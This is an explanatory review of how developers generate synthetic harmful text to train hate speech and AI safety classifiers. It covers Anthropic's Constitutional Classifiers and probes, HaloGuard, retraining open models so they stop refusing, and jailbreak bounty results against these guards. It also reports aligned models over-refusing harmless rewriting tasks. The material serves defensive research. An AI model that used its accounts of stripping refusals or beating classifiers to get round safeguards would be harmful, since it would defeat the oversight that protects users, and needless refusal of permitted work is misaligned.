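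The case for complying is that refusal hurts defenders more than attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* points out that attackers can use unaligned tools, while defenders who use aligned systems lose time and capability. The PersonaHate results support the point about attackers for hate speech, since Llama 3.1 8B answered nearly every prompt and can run on a single graphics processor. But detector developers can download the same model. If open-weight models are good enough for a harasser, they may also be good enough for training a detector, in which case a refusal from Claude or Gemini hinders neither of them much.

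The disagreement is therefore about what the best hosted models would add. They might help a harasser write more persuasive abuse tailored to a particular victim, or vary a message enough that a platform doesn't notice hundreds of accounts posting it. They might also give a developer examples of coded language, less common languages, and attacks on groups that smaller models describe only in clichés. For ordinary hate speech, developers probably gain more than harassers, because a detector needs thousands of varied examples, while harassers can hurt someone with a few sentences they write themselves. The argument for refusal is much stronger for instructions for making a weapon, even if refusal deprives a guard model of useful examples, because one correct answer could be enough to cause great harm.

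Verified access is a middle position in which the provider checks who the developer is and relaxes the safeguards for that developer alone. In the earlier example, if the check accepted 90% of detector developers and 1% of everyone else, about 96% of the people approved would be building detectors. Anthropic has such programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and OpenAI can grant case-by-case exceptions to specific partners. Neither company's policy includes a named programme for people who build hate speech detectors.

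For hate speech, this seems better than refusing everyone or trusting everyone, but checks take time, and a university group or a small moderation company may find it harder to qualify than a large platform. Permission to generate the text would also have to cover training on it, since relaxing the safeguards doesn't by itself change the terms on outputs.

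## Models that do not refuse, working from a written policy

A developer can avoid refusals by using a model that was never trained to refuse, or one that has been retrained to comply. The most capable of these models are the hardest to get.

### Who has an unrestricted generator

The companies that build the leading models also have the best unrestricted, or "helpful-only", models. These can have the same pretraining as a public chatbot, so they can write about specialised subjects that smaller models describe badly. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic used one to write training data for detectors. Outside developers normally can't do the same, because a model that answers any question about weapons is too dangerous to offer to the public.

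Researchers can instead download open-weight models that do not refuse, often called uncensored models. *UniGuard* used one to rewrite 1,000 cases from publicly available safety datasets. It turned each case into a long conversation, a log of an AI agent using software tools, and a log of several agents working together. The original cases were mostly single requests and answers, and guard models trained on those can fail badly on logs. Before training on the rewritten cases, *UniGuard*'s small guard model had an F1 of 9.8% on a test made of agent logs. Afterward it reached 66.4%, about level with OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.2. An aligned model might also have written some of this data.

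Chu and colleagues had uncensored models rewrite 200 harmful posts from 4chan, and OpenAI's moderation service still rated 184 of the new versions harmful. That is a high yield, but rewriting a real post is easier than inventing one.

The remaining option is to retrain an open-weight model on real harmful text, which requires both the text and the hardware. The second stage of *ToxiLab* did this with Mistral-7B, using 3,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless texts from collections of hate speech, violence and sexual content. The researchers then had the retrained model write new harmful texts, removed duplicates, added the rest to the real data and trained a small classifier on the combined data. The table gives that classifier's F1 for each generator.

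| Kind of text | Mistral before retraining | Mistral after five passes | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.534 | 0.835 | 0.628 |
| Hate speech | 0.608 | 0.672 | 0.628 |
| Violence | 0.700 | 0.713 | 0.649 |
| Self-harm | 0.560 | 0.541 | 0.583 |
| Attacks on public figures | 0.906 | 0.929 | not tested |

The retraining mix contained no self-harm examples, which may be why detection of self-harm didn't improve. With 2,500 test texts, the drop is small enough to be chance. When the researchers added harmful examples written by GPT to the mix, F1 on self-harm rose to 0.788, presumably because some of those examples concerned self-harm.

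The retraining probably did more to improve Mistral's imitation of real text than to remove refusals. Even before retraining, at least 85% of its attempts at hate speech were valid. Variety in the retraining data also seems to matter. Retraining on hate speech alone gave a classifier with an F1 of 0.590 on hate, lower than with the original Mistral, whereas retraining on the mixture raised it to 0.672.

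The results are hard to generalise. The datasets are private, so nobody else can repeat the test, and the classifier is a simple network with two hidden layers, much weaker than the detectors developers use now. The table has no row for a classifier trained on the real texts alone, so it ranks the generators without showing that any of them improved the classifier. The GPT-4 figure for sexual content, 0.628, is also doubtful because it is the same as the figure for hate speech, and a second table in the paper gives 0.591.

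*Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) studies steering, an alternative to retraining that changes a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it writes) but not its parameters. The paper chooses between settings using the harmonic mean of three scores, which measure how often the text is harmful as intended, how coherent it is and how varied it is. A setting therefore scores low if it produces harmful text that is incoherent or repetitive.

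### Six steps from a policy to a detector

An unrestricted generator still needs instructions about what to write. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers take theirs from a written policy, which the company calls a constitution. The detectors guard a chatbot against people who try to extract information about chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues built them as follows:

1. They write two lists in plain language. The forbidden list has topics such as acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. The permitted list has ordinary chemistry, such as how soap works, and everyday requests, including gardening advice. It also has harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as making a fake ID, because this detector has only one job and other safeguards deal with forgery.
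2. A helpful-only model writes requests that cover the categories on both lists. For each request, it then writes harmful and harmless answers.
3. Another language model removes stray refusals, which even a helpful-only model sometimes produces.
4. Automatic edits multiply the examples by paraphrasing them, translating them and adding disguises that attackers are known to use.
5. The team adds a pool of ordinary harmless requests and answers, which it collected from contractors and not from customers' conversations.
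6. They train one detector for requests and one for answers, then set the thresholds so that false alarms on separate collections of chats stay below fixed limits.

The detector for answers has to work while the chatbot is still writing, so that the system can stop a dangerous answer partway. But each label applies to a complete answer. Sharma and colleagues therefore train the detector to predict the final label after every token, which is a word or a piece of one. For an answer of T tokens with label y, the penalty is

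L = λN + C(y, p₁) + C(y, p₂) + … + C(y, p_T).

Here pₖ is the detector's estimate, after k tokens, of the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. C is the cross-entropy penalty, N is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly, and λ is the weight on N.

The gardening forum can illustrate a drawback of this. Suppose one post reads "I have six tomato seedlings, two pounds each" and another reads "I have six tomato seedlings and they have gone yellow". The opening words are the same, but they are labeled 1 in the first post and 0 in the second. If both kinds of post are equally common, the penalty for those words is lowest at an estimate of 0.5, even though they don't offer anything for sale.

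Both detectors worked best when trained from a model with pretraining only. Starting from an aligned model gave worse results, probably because the general concept of harm it had learned conflicted with the policy. For example, an aligned model may treat every mention of explosives as dangerous, while this policy covers only chemical weapons. A helpful-only model was also a worse starting point, even though it is the best kind of model for writing the data.

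### How well the 2025 classifiers worked

The first of two versions Anthropic tested was a prototype that it opened to outside attackers, with rewards of up to $15,000. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. None found a method that got the model to answer all ten in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

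The second version had a longer permitted list, more training data and new thresholds. With these classifiers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused over 95% of 5,681 attacks of kinds held out from training, compared with 14% without them. The researchers assembled these attacks, and the outside attackers never targeted this version. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also increased computation by 23.7%.

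False alarms were more common in conversations about chemistry, where the classifiers blocked a further 3.4% that Claude had been willing to answer, about nine times the increase in general traffic. On a set of very hard but harmless chemistry questions, the false-positive rate was 26%, compared with 1.5% on easier ones. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, so the smaller ones may have made some of them because they didn't know enough chemistry.

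One experiment supports the earlier argument about training on harmful text alone. Sharma and colleagues retrained the classifiers without the synthetic examples from the permitted list, but kept the general pool of harmless text. Including the examples improved robustness to attack by over 40%, so the general pool couldn't replace them. The harmless examples help because a classifier that confuses soap-making with weapons needs a high threshold to keep false alarms within the limit, and then it misses real attacks. Dropping any of the list's three groups, even the requests with no chemistry in them, also made the classifiers worse.

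The tests also compared trained classifiers with a model that simply reads the policy. Sharma and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a description of what to block, in one version with 32 worked examples, and had it judge the same attacks. The trained classifiers caught more of them, although they were built from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, and they improved with more synthetic training data. Both models are now two years old, so a current model given the policy might come closer to the trained classifiers' performance.

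### What changed in 2026

Attackers later found weaknesses in the design, mainly because one detector checked the request and the other checked only the answer. In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the answer together with the request (*Constitutional Classifiers++*). This took 50% more compute, so they added a lighter classifier that screens exchanges first and sends only the suspicious ones to the better classifier.

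In the final system, the first check is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the chatbot has already computed while writing. In the paper's example, a probe on a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer needs about 2 × 46 × 4,096, or 377,000, operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, or 21,000 times as many.

The table compares the systems. In it, a serious flaw means an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

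| System | Cost, relative to the 2025 design | Serious flaws found per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers, as in 2025 | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and answer | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe first | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about one-fortieth of the compute of the single classifier. Its refusal rate is 0.05%, compared with 0.073% for the old design when rebuilt for this comparison. The fall appears larger in the paper, which contrasts 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points reported in 2025.

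The flaw rates are based on 13, 2, 5 and 1 discoveries, too few to rank the three newer systems, though together those three had 8 flaws, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. No attacker in the reward programme got the final system to answer all eight questions. Experts outside the programme did so with the version that first runs a classifier that needs little compute, but it took considerable effort and automated tools.

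The training data changed much less than the architecture. Cunningham and colleagues again generated it from a policy by the 2025 method. They did find a remedy for the problem of the shared opening words. When they train the probe, each position k in a text gets the weight

wₖ = exp(zₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ),

where z is the probe's score, averaged over 16 tokens and not yet converted to a probability, and τ is a constant that they set to 1. A position with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. The probe can therefore treat "I have six tomato seedlings" as harmless at almost no cost, even in a post that turns into a sale. A confident alarm in a harmless text has a high weight, so the training penalises it heavily.

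The probe did as well when trained on about a quarter of the synthetic text as on larger amounts. For further progress, Cunningham and colleagues suggest using data that looks more like real traffic and synthetic examples aimed at particular mistakes.

Google uses a similar method. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) pairs a probe with a language model that checks only the uncertain cases. Google drew on the findings for the probes it runs on Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The paper also reports that probes trained on short texts do badly on long ones, so a developer who generates only short examples may get a detector that fails on long pasted documents.

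### HaloGuard and its harmless twins

Anthropic has not released its classifiers. *HaloGuard 1.0*, the July 2026 report from Astroware AI, applies the same approach to models that anyone can download. It covers only requests, but includes far more kinds of harm than Anthropic's classifiers do. Its policy has 29 parts on harms, from fraud to self-harm, and 17 on ordinary uses such as cooking and programming. These divide into 2,940 subcategories, and the generator writes examples for each. Earlier open guard models typically use 9 to 14 categories.

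Of the 2,940 subcategories, 524 cover ordinary uses, and the other 2,416 apparently include both harms and their harmless counterparts. Narrow subcategories make the generated examples more varied, because a generator given a broad instruction such as "write requests about theft" tends to repeat a few typical examples. They also make the harmless counterpart of each harm easier to identify.

HaloGuard's developers call these counterparts twins. Each is a harmless look-alike written to match a particular harm. For a policy against theft, the harmful request might be "How can I take tomatoes from my neighbour's greenhouse without anyone noticing?" Its twin could be "How can I notice if anyone takes tomatoes from my greenhouse?" The words "take", "tomatoes", "greenhouse" and "notice" appear under both labels, so a detector can't use them to tell the requests apart.

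The generator writes both requests at once, in the style of the same real request, so that length and tone don't reveal the label either. The developers also add disguises and unusual formatting to both kinds of request. They keep each pair together when they split the corpus into training and test sets, because a detector trained on one request might recognise the topic of the other.

Of the 1.26 million records, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but resemble harmful ones, and 17% are ordinary requests. The harmless lookalikes are matched to the harmful records by subcategory, so many individual texts have no direct counterpart.

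Examples this close to the line are risky if mislabeled. Anthropic left one source of harmless examples out of its second version because they were too similar to the forbidden categories and made the training data noisier. HaloGuard's developers accept the risk, but a separate step rejects or rewrites any twin that contains usable instructions.

An early version of HaloGuard was trained on translations of harmful requests but not harmless ones, so it learned to treat text in a non-Latin script as dangerous. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The released version's training data also includes harmless translations, in 46 languages.

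### HaloGuard's results

The smaller HaloGuard model has 0.8 billion parameters and an average F1 of 90.9% on seven public tests of English requests. The best of the eight open models it was compared with, PolyGuard-Qwen, has seven billion parameters and averages 87.0%. Training the smaller HaloGuard model took eight hours on two graphics processors, so nearly all the work of building this kind of detector goes into the data.

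Part of HaloGuard's lead could come from familiarity with the tests. To make the synthetic requests realistic, the developers modelled them on real ones, including some from the training portions of WildGuard, ToxicChat and two versions of Aegis. Four of the seven tests come from those same collections. The developers never used the test portions, but the detector could still have learned each collection's style. HaloGuard leads PolyGuard-Qwen by an average of 4.5 points on those four tests and 3.2 points on the other three, where it leads on one and ties on two. Familiarity therefore doesn't explain the whole lead, but the evidence for an advantage beyond it is thin.

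The developers argue that HaloGuard's scores are too low. They reviewed 1,420 of its apparent errors against their own policy and decided that the test's label was wrong in 51.5% of them. Some of these corrections are easy to accept, such as a request for a joke about men that the test had labelled harmful. With the corrections, F1 rises to 95.3%. But the developers reviewed only the cases where HaloGuard disagreed with the label. Cases where both were wrong still count as successes, so a review like this can hardly lower the score.

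The small model is much less accurate in some other languages. On a multilingual test, it flagged 68.5% of harmless requests in the Indic languages and 62.7% in the Southeast Asian ones. Even in English it flagged 22.1%, far above the 4.3% on the seven main tests. The report attributes the results in the two weak groups to a shortage of harmful examples, which arose partly because the translating models refused some requests. The cause is still unclear, because the report's own figures don't fit this explanation. Harmful texts make up a larger share of the Indic data (28.7%) and the Southeast Asian data (30.1%) than of the Chinese, Japanese and Korean data (25.4%), where the false-positive rate was only 22.5%.

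The report gives inconsistent results for the larger, four-billion-parameter model. One part lists a false-positive rate of 3.5% and says the extra size mainly reduces false alarms, while another lists 4.7% and says it mainly reduces missed harm. Both put its F1 at about 92%, so the larger model is probably a little better, but a developer can't tell which kind of error it mainly reduces.

HaloGuard detects when people ask a chatbot for something harmful. By design, it scores a plain insult close to zero because the insult contains no request, so it also doesn't replace a hate speech detector on a social network.

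### Dangerous generators and dangerous datasets

All these methods produce something that could do harm if it leaked. An unrestricted generator is the most flexible of these because it can write new material for whoever has it. A laboratory can restrict access to a helpful-only model and shut it down, but nobody can recall the copies of a retrained open-weight model once a researcher publishes it.

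The danger of a dataset can depend on whether it includes answers or only requests. HaloGuard's corpus consists of requests, and a request for forbidden instructions doesn't contain them. Anthropic's training data includes answers, written by a capable model that wasn't trained to refuse. A collection of such answers about chemical weapons could help an attacker more than any of the detectors would help a defender. This distinction doesn't apply to hate speech, because each example is itself the harmful content.

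Researchers differ in what they release. Sharma and colleagues published the method and an example policy, but left out some details to protect the system. Astroware AI released HaloGuard's parameters. *UniGuard* plans to release its dataset publicly and, in its ethics statement, calls for clear documentation, warnings and, where needed, access controls. According to the statement, the uncensored model served only to make training data, but the statement can't bind people who download the dataset.

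Publishing a detector also carries risks. *UniGuard* warns that attackers can study what a guard model flags and learn to narrowly avoid detection. Anyone who has the model's parameters can test thousands of variations without a provider watching.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from looking for mistakes. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* says in its ethics statement that false alarms could fall most heavily on groups whose language differs from the training data, and that the researchers did not check for this. It adds that developers must test such detectors on real harmful text before using them. Speakers of Hindi or Thai can measure the false alarms of an open detector like HaloGuard themselves, but they depend on the company to do it for a closed one.

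The case for sharing hate speech data with vetted researchers is therefore fairly strong, because the text adds little to what a harasser can already get and sharing it lets other people find its errors. For answers about weapons, it makes more sense to publish the policy and the test results and keep the examples private. Outside testers can still probe the finished detector, as Anthropic's did, but they can't check whether its training labels were right.

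## Indirect methods: editing real text and generating the harmless side

A developer who has some real harmful text but no unrestricted generator can give an aligned model tasks it is less likely to refuse. The model can rewrite abusive text to make it harmless, produce variations of real examples, or write only the harmless examples in a training set.

### Rewriting harmful posts as harmless ones

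Developers can create harmless look-alikes through detoxification, which removes the abuse from a post but keeps the rest of its meaning. The equivalent on the gardening forum would be changing "Six tomato seedlings, two pounds each, collect today" to "I have grown six tomato seedlings".

*SynthDetoxM* (Moskovskiy, Sushko and colleagues, 2025) contains 16,000 such pairs, 4,000 each in German, French, Spanish and Russian. The team took posts that people had labelled toxic in existing datasets and had nine open-weight models rewrite them, giving the models a few examples of good rewrites. A small classifier removed refusals. The team then scored each rewrite by multiplying the estimated probability that it isn't toxic by its similarity in meaning to the original, and kept the rewrites that scored highest. This method gives low scores to refusals, which have little in common with the post, and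 to unchanged copies, which are still toxic.

To test the pairs, the team trained a three-billion-parameter language model on them to detoxify posts. The table gives the model's overall score, which is the product of the same two numbers and a third number representing fluency. There were no human-written French pairs for comparison.

| Training pairs per language | German | Russian | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
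| 400 written by people | 0.383 | 0.434 | 0.335 |
| 400 synthetic, average of ten sets | 0.463 | 0.478 | 0.416 |
| 4,000 synthetic | 0.484 | 0.521 | 0.471 |

The apparent advantage of synthetic pairs at equal size nearly disappears in a second table in the paper. In German, the score there is 0.446 for human pairs and 0.460 for 400 synthetic ones, and in Russian the scores are 0.472 and 0.475. The German scores also varied widely among the ten synthetic sets, with a standard deviation of 0.117. The advantage of 4,000 synthetic pairs over 400 human ones is better supported, because it appears in both tables and all three languages.

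However, these models are trained to rewrite text, not to detect harm, and pairs that are good for one task can be misleading for the other. The Russian originals contained 4,467 words from a list of toxic terms, while the rewrites contained 14. A detector trained on these pairs could do well just by looking for swearwords. HaloGuard's twins prevent this by using similar vocabulary on both sides. Detoxified pairs are more useful for teaching a detector that a topic is harmless, because both versions keep the same topic.

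Hate speech is harder to make harmless than ordinary swearing because a faithful rewrite of a hateful post can express the same hostility politely. The training set then contains hateful text labeled harmless. Moskovskiy and colleagues worked only with explicit toxicity. In *LLM in the Loop*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) tried hate speech, giving GPT-4o mini 11,905 posts from four existing datasets. The model initially failed to rewrite 4,103 posts (34%), even though the task was to remove the hate. A different request produced rewrites for 474 of these, leaving 8,276 pairs and 3,629 posts without a harmless version.

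Those 3,629 posts are probably unrepresentative. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* found that the posts models refuse to detoxify tend to be more toxic than average. Attacks on nationalities were 1.63 times as common among the refused posts as in the full dataset. The ratio was 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political views, but only 0.81 for gender. If a developer keeps the unmatched posts, attacks on nationalities will have fewer harmless counterparts than attacks on women, and naming a nationality becomes a stronger clue to hate, as "all immigrants" probably did for OpenAI's early detector. Dropping the unmatched posts avoids this imbalance but loses some of the worst abuse.

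Machine rewrites also differ from human ones. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4o mini detoxify the same texts that crowdworkers had already detoxified, then trained the same small model on each version. When trained on the machine rewrites, the small model produced fluent sentences 91% of the time, compared with 71% when trained on the human ones. But it preserved less of the original meaning, with a similarity of 0.70 instead of 0.85. *People Make Better Edits* (2023) compared similar edits by humans and language models as training data for detectors, and found that the human edits were better. Models have improved a lot since then, so the gap may be smaller now.

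### Tasks that leave the text harmful

A developer who needs more harmful text has to give the model a task whose output is still harmful. Chu and colleagues paired nine ordinary tasks with harmful texts, and their results show how often this works. The table gives results for six of the tasks, averaged over the nine models.

| Task | Outputs flagged as harmful |
|---|---|
| Translate the text | 51% |
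| Summarise it | 40% |
| Explain it | 35% |
| Polish it | 32% |
| Extend it | 27% |
| Write new posts on its topic | 7% |

New posts would add the most to a training set, but models rarely wrote harmful ones. Translated posts are valuable to developers working in another language, but polished posts add little because they are nearly copies of the originals.

Averaged over the nine tasks, 39% of Gemini 3 Pro's outputs and 36% of GPT-5.2's were harmful. The rate for the older GPT-4 Turbo was 22%, so newer models aren't always stricter. Hate speech produced the fewest harmful outputs of the ten kinds of harm. On average, a hateful text led to harmful output in 0.9 of the nine tasks, compared with 4.8 for a text with graphic violence. This approach is therefore less useful for building a hate speech detector than one would expect from the overall rates.

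These figures count outputs that OpenAI's moderation service flagged, not requests that the models accepted. An unflagged output could be a refusal, a toned-down translation or a good neutral summary. The service was also only about 80% accurate on a sample that people had labelled.

### ToxiCraft and its 200 seeds

ToxiCraft (2024) was an early attempt to generate many texts from a few seeds. Hui and colleagues had GPT-4 identify what made each seed harmful, then write variations with changes in tone, topic and surrounding conversation. They added the best variations to the seeds and repeated the process. They aimed for 1,000 synthetic texts for each of four datasets and reported success rates between 52% and 79%. On the dataset with the 79% rate, Llama 3 8B reached only 22%.

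The table gives the macro-F1 of a BERT detector trained on the results.

| Training data | AHSD (hate and offence) | HTPO (US election) | HASOC (hate and offence) | CMS (sexism) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiCraft, 50 seeds | 62.4 | 40.6 | 15.2 | 53.2 |
| ToxiCraft, 100 seeds | 74.7 | 47.8 | 27.3 | 75.6 |
| ToxiCraft, 150 seeds | 85.5 | 58.0 | 44.1 | 86.0 |
| ToxiCraft, 200 seeds | 89.0 | 70.3 | 58.9 | 86.3 |
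| All real labels | 86.0 | 74.0 | 58.2 | 85.2 |

With 200 seeds, the detector did slightly better on three of the four datasets than one trained on all the real labels. The target for synthetic texts was the same in every row, so the additional real seeds seem to make a large difference.

But the low scores are suspicious. About 78% of the HASOC texts are harmless, so a detector that called everything harmless would get a macro-F1 of about 44, and one that called everything harmful would get about 18. A score of 15.2 is lower than both, which suggests that something besides a shortage of seeds went wrong.

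In the election dataset, 200 seeds are most of the harmful tweets available for training, since only about 246 of its 351 harmful tweets are in the training portion. The paper also doesn't test a detector trained on the seeds alone, so it's unclear how much GPT-4's text added to them. Hui and colleagues acknowledge that data leakage may have helped on AHSD, which had been public since 2017. If GPT-4's pretraining data included AHSD, some of the texts it generated could be close to the test texts.

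### GRAID's two stages

Generated variations can stop matching their label or stay too close to the seed. In *GRAID*, Rad, Purpura and colleagues (2025) at the American bank Capital One tried to control both problems when building classifiers for requests to AI systems.

In the first stage, they retrain Llama 3.1 8B to rebuild a harmful request from a rough numerical summary of it. The model represents each token x as a list of numbers e(x), and the summary of a request with n tokens is the sum

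t = e(x₁) + e(x₂) + … + e(xₙ).

A sum doesn't record the order of the tokens, so the model can't recover the exact request and writes something similar. The training penalty is

L = C + α Σᵢ wᵢ‖t − eᵢ‖, where wᵢ = exp(−‖t − eᵢ‖) / Σⱼ exp(−‖t − eⱼ‖).

C is the cross-entropy penalty for predicting the text badly, eᵢ represents the i-th token of the output, and ‖t − eᵢ‖ is that token's distance from the summary t. The constant α controls how much the distances count, and Rad and colleagues set it to 3. Because the weights wᵢ are largest for the nearest tokens, the model can lower the overall penalty by producing at least one token close to t. The aim is to give the new requests much the same spread as the real ones.

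In the second stage, another model writes four variations of each text. A variation passes if its cosine similarity to the original is at most 0.85, the original label still fits, and it makes one of the requested kinds of change. A language model judges the label and the change. When a variation fails, the generator receives an explanation and tries again, up to five times.

Refusals are still a problem with indirect methods. Rad and colleagues used Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral, because it refuses less often than other models. Their early experiments with Llama 3 were less successful.

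The experiment began with 600 real requests for each of four kinds of harm, drawn from two public datasets, BeaverTails and WildGuard. The first stage added 600 per kind and the second added 1,200. The table gives F1 scores for two BERT-like classifiers.

| Training data | BeaverTails, ModernBERT | BeaverTails, RoBERTa | WildGuard, ModernBERT | WildGuard, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real requests | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
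| Plus first stage | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Plus both stages | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Plus both stages, second one unchecked | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

Most of the gain came from the first stage. On average, the second stage added three points with the checks and nothing without them.

The gains are less relevant to detection than they look. In nearly every row of the results, the overall F1 is the average of the scores for the four kinds of harm, so the classifiers apparently sorted harmful requests by kind and never had to recognise a harmless one. Rad and colleagues also didn't compare their synthetic requests with copies of the real ones, although copying can work surprisingly well when examples are few.

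### How ToxiGAN trains its generators

ToxiGAN uses Llama 3.2 1B, a small aligned language model, only to write neutral sentences modelled on a dataset's harmless posts. Separate generators write the harmful text, one for each kind of abuse. Each is an LSTM, an older and much smaller type of neural network, first trained on real examples of that abuse. It has no safety training and has learned little beyond those examples. Li and colleagues chose this arrangement partly because getting a commercial model to write abuse may violate its provider's rules.

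After this first training, the generators alternate between two objectives. In odd-numbered steps, the generator Gᵢ for the i-th kind of abuse learns to move away from neutral text. Its penalty is

L(odd) = E[max cos(Φ(Gᵢ(z)), Φ(x))], with the maximum over all x in B.

Here z is random noise that makes the outputs differ, and Gᵢ(z) is the sentence the generator writes. B is the pool of neutral sentences, Φ converts a sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, cos is the similarity of two such lists, and E is the average over many outputs. If a generated sentence has similarities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 to three neutral sentences, its penalty is 0.8. The generator can lower this penalty only by making its sentence less similar to the closest neutral one.

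Gibberish is also far from neutral text, so this objective alone wouldn't produce convincing abuse. In even-numbered steps, the generator learns to resemble the real thing:

L(even) = E[1 − Dᵢ(Gᵢ(z))].

Dᵢ is a BERT discriminator's estimate of the probability that a sentence is real abuse of kind i. If the discriminator gives a sentence 0.7, the penalty is 0.3. The discriminator keeps training on real posts, the generators' output and Llama's sentences, so fooling it gets harder. If the gardening forum used this method for sales posts, the odd steps would push the output away from questions about yellow seedlings, and the even steps would pull it towards real offers.

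Li and colleagues considered adding the two penalties together, but the penalties change at different rates during training, so with a fixed weighting one could outweigh the other. They did not test a combined penalty. With BERT as the detector, removing the odd steps from ToxiGAN reduced its average F1 on hateful text from 46.7 to 45.7, and removing the neutral sentences as well reduced it to 44.3.

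### ToxiGAN against simpler methods

The main comparison uses Waseem and Hovy's tweets, HateXplain, messages from the chat service Discord, and Reddit comments. For each method, Li and colleagues kept half of the real training data and replaced the other half with the method's output. They used ToxiCraft's prompts for the two GPT models. The table gives F1 on the hateful labels, averaged over the four datasets and five runs.

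| Replacement for the missing half | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.0 | 46.4 |
| Copies of the remaining harmful texts | 44.6 | 46.6 |
| Back-translation | 45.6 | 47.2 |
| Text from Mistral 7B, with five real examples per request | 45.5 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4.1 text | 42.7 | 45.6 |
| GPT-4o text | 43.9 | 47.0 |
| ToxiGAN text | 46.7 | 48.4 |
| The real texts and labels | 46.4 | 48.8 |

Even the real half raised the score by only 2.4 points, so all the methods had little room to improve it. ToxiGAN beat back-translation by 1.1 points with BERT, but beat Mistral by only half a point with RoBERTa. The paper doesn't report the spread across the five runs, so differences this small are hard to interpret.

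ToxiGAN's win over real labels with BERT looks like noise. With RoBERTa, the real labels scored higher. On Waseem and Hovy's tweets, ten of the eleven augmentation methods beat the real labels with BERT, which suggests a weak baseline rather than a particular strength of ToxiGAN. On the other three datasets, the real labels led ToxiGAN by an average of half a point. Li and colleagues report gains of 1.2 and 1.6 points in macro-F1 with two newer detectors, but they tested those only on Waseem and Hovy's tweets and didn't compare ToxiGAN with any other method.

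Li and colleagues suggest that alignment diluted the GPT text, leaving it fluent but too neutral to be much use for training a detector. Their example from GPT-4o is consistent with this. It is a sentence in favour of letting Muslim women take part in politics, which would have been labelled as religious hate in the training set.

They did not test the explanation, though. Toxicity scores for the GPT text would have helped, but they report automatic scores only for ToxiGAN's text. The drop in performance was also concentrated in one dataset. With BERT, GPT-4o text lowered F1 on HateXplain from 34.6 to 29.3, but raised it on the tweets and the Discord messages and barely changed it on Reddit. Dilution could still explain this, because Li and colleagues grouped HateXplain's merely offensive posts with its harmless ones, so a text that was rude but not hateful would be mislabelled there.

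The choice of model matters too. GPT-4.1 has the lowest score in the table, but the paper's link for it leads to nano, the smallest version, so the score probably doesn't represent the full model. With RoBERTa, text generated by GPT-4o did better than copying.

ToxiGAN generates text quickly once it is trained. Training for HateXplain took about 13 hours on one graphics processor, and generating 16,000 texts then took roughly a minute. GPT-4o took 21 hours and cost $44 for the same number. Back-translation needed no training and took about five hours, so a developer who wants a single batch may reasonably prefer it.

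### Starting from nothing

All of these methods need real harmful text. SynthDetoxM uses a toxic post for every pair, ToxiCraft did best with 200 seeds, and GRAID started from 600 requests per kind of harm. ToxiGAN can work with less, but its generators learn abuse only from real examples. The rarest category in its data, discrimination on Discord, has 145 messages. About 58 remained after Li and colleagues set aside the test data and removed half of the rest.

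These methods suit a developer who has a small or lopsided collection, but are of little use to one who has no examples. Collecting even 200 seed examples of a new hateful expression can take weeks. To start sooner, the developer has to write the first examples by hand or find a generator that will write them from a description.

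## What generated text lacks: variety, realism and reliable labels

Even when a generator doesn't refuse to write harmful text, it can produce poor training data. Suppose the gardening forum's developers ask for a thousand sales posts and get a thousand. If nearly all offer tomato seedlings, the set lacks variety. If every post is a tidy, well-punctuated sentence, the set lacks realism, since real sellers also write posts like "6 toms 2 quid pm me". If fifty of the posts merely praise someone's tomatoes, the set lacks label fidelity, because those fifty are labeled as sales posts but don't offer anything for sale. Developers can count open refusals, but counting the finished posts doesn't reveal any of these faults.

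### Measuring variety

The simplest measures of variety count words. The type-token ratio is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "Tomato seedlings for sale, lovely tomato seedlings" has seven words, five of them different, so its ratio is 0.71. Another measure is the share of words that occur only once. Both tend to fall as a text gets longer, because common words recur, so they are only comparable between texts of similar length. *SLURG* (2025), a study of synthetic forum posts containing logical fallacies, found that the share of words occurring only once rose from 0.76 to 0.85 when the prompt included more labelled examples. The labels also became more accurate, but readers found the posts written with the most examples less realistic.

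Word counts can't measure variety of meaning. "Tomato seedlings, two pounds each" and "Young tomato plants at £2 apiece" share one word but make the same offer. Researchers therefore turn each text into a list of numbers, e, that represents its meaning, as ToxiGAN does, and average the distance between texts over all pairs:

D = average of [1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)] over all pairs i < j.

If the three pairs among three posts have similarities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5, their distances are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.5, and the average distance, D, is 0.4. Zhang and colleagues, who built the PersonaHate collection, found that assigning fictional characters made a generator's output more varied by this measure.

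They also used fill distance, which compares the generated texts with a reference collection. It is the largest distance from any reference text to its closest generated text. If the reference posts include one offering a spade for sale and the generated posts are all about tomatoes, the fill distance is large, even if the tomato posts are worded in many different ways.

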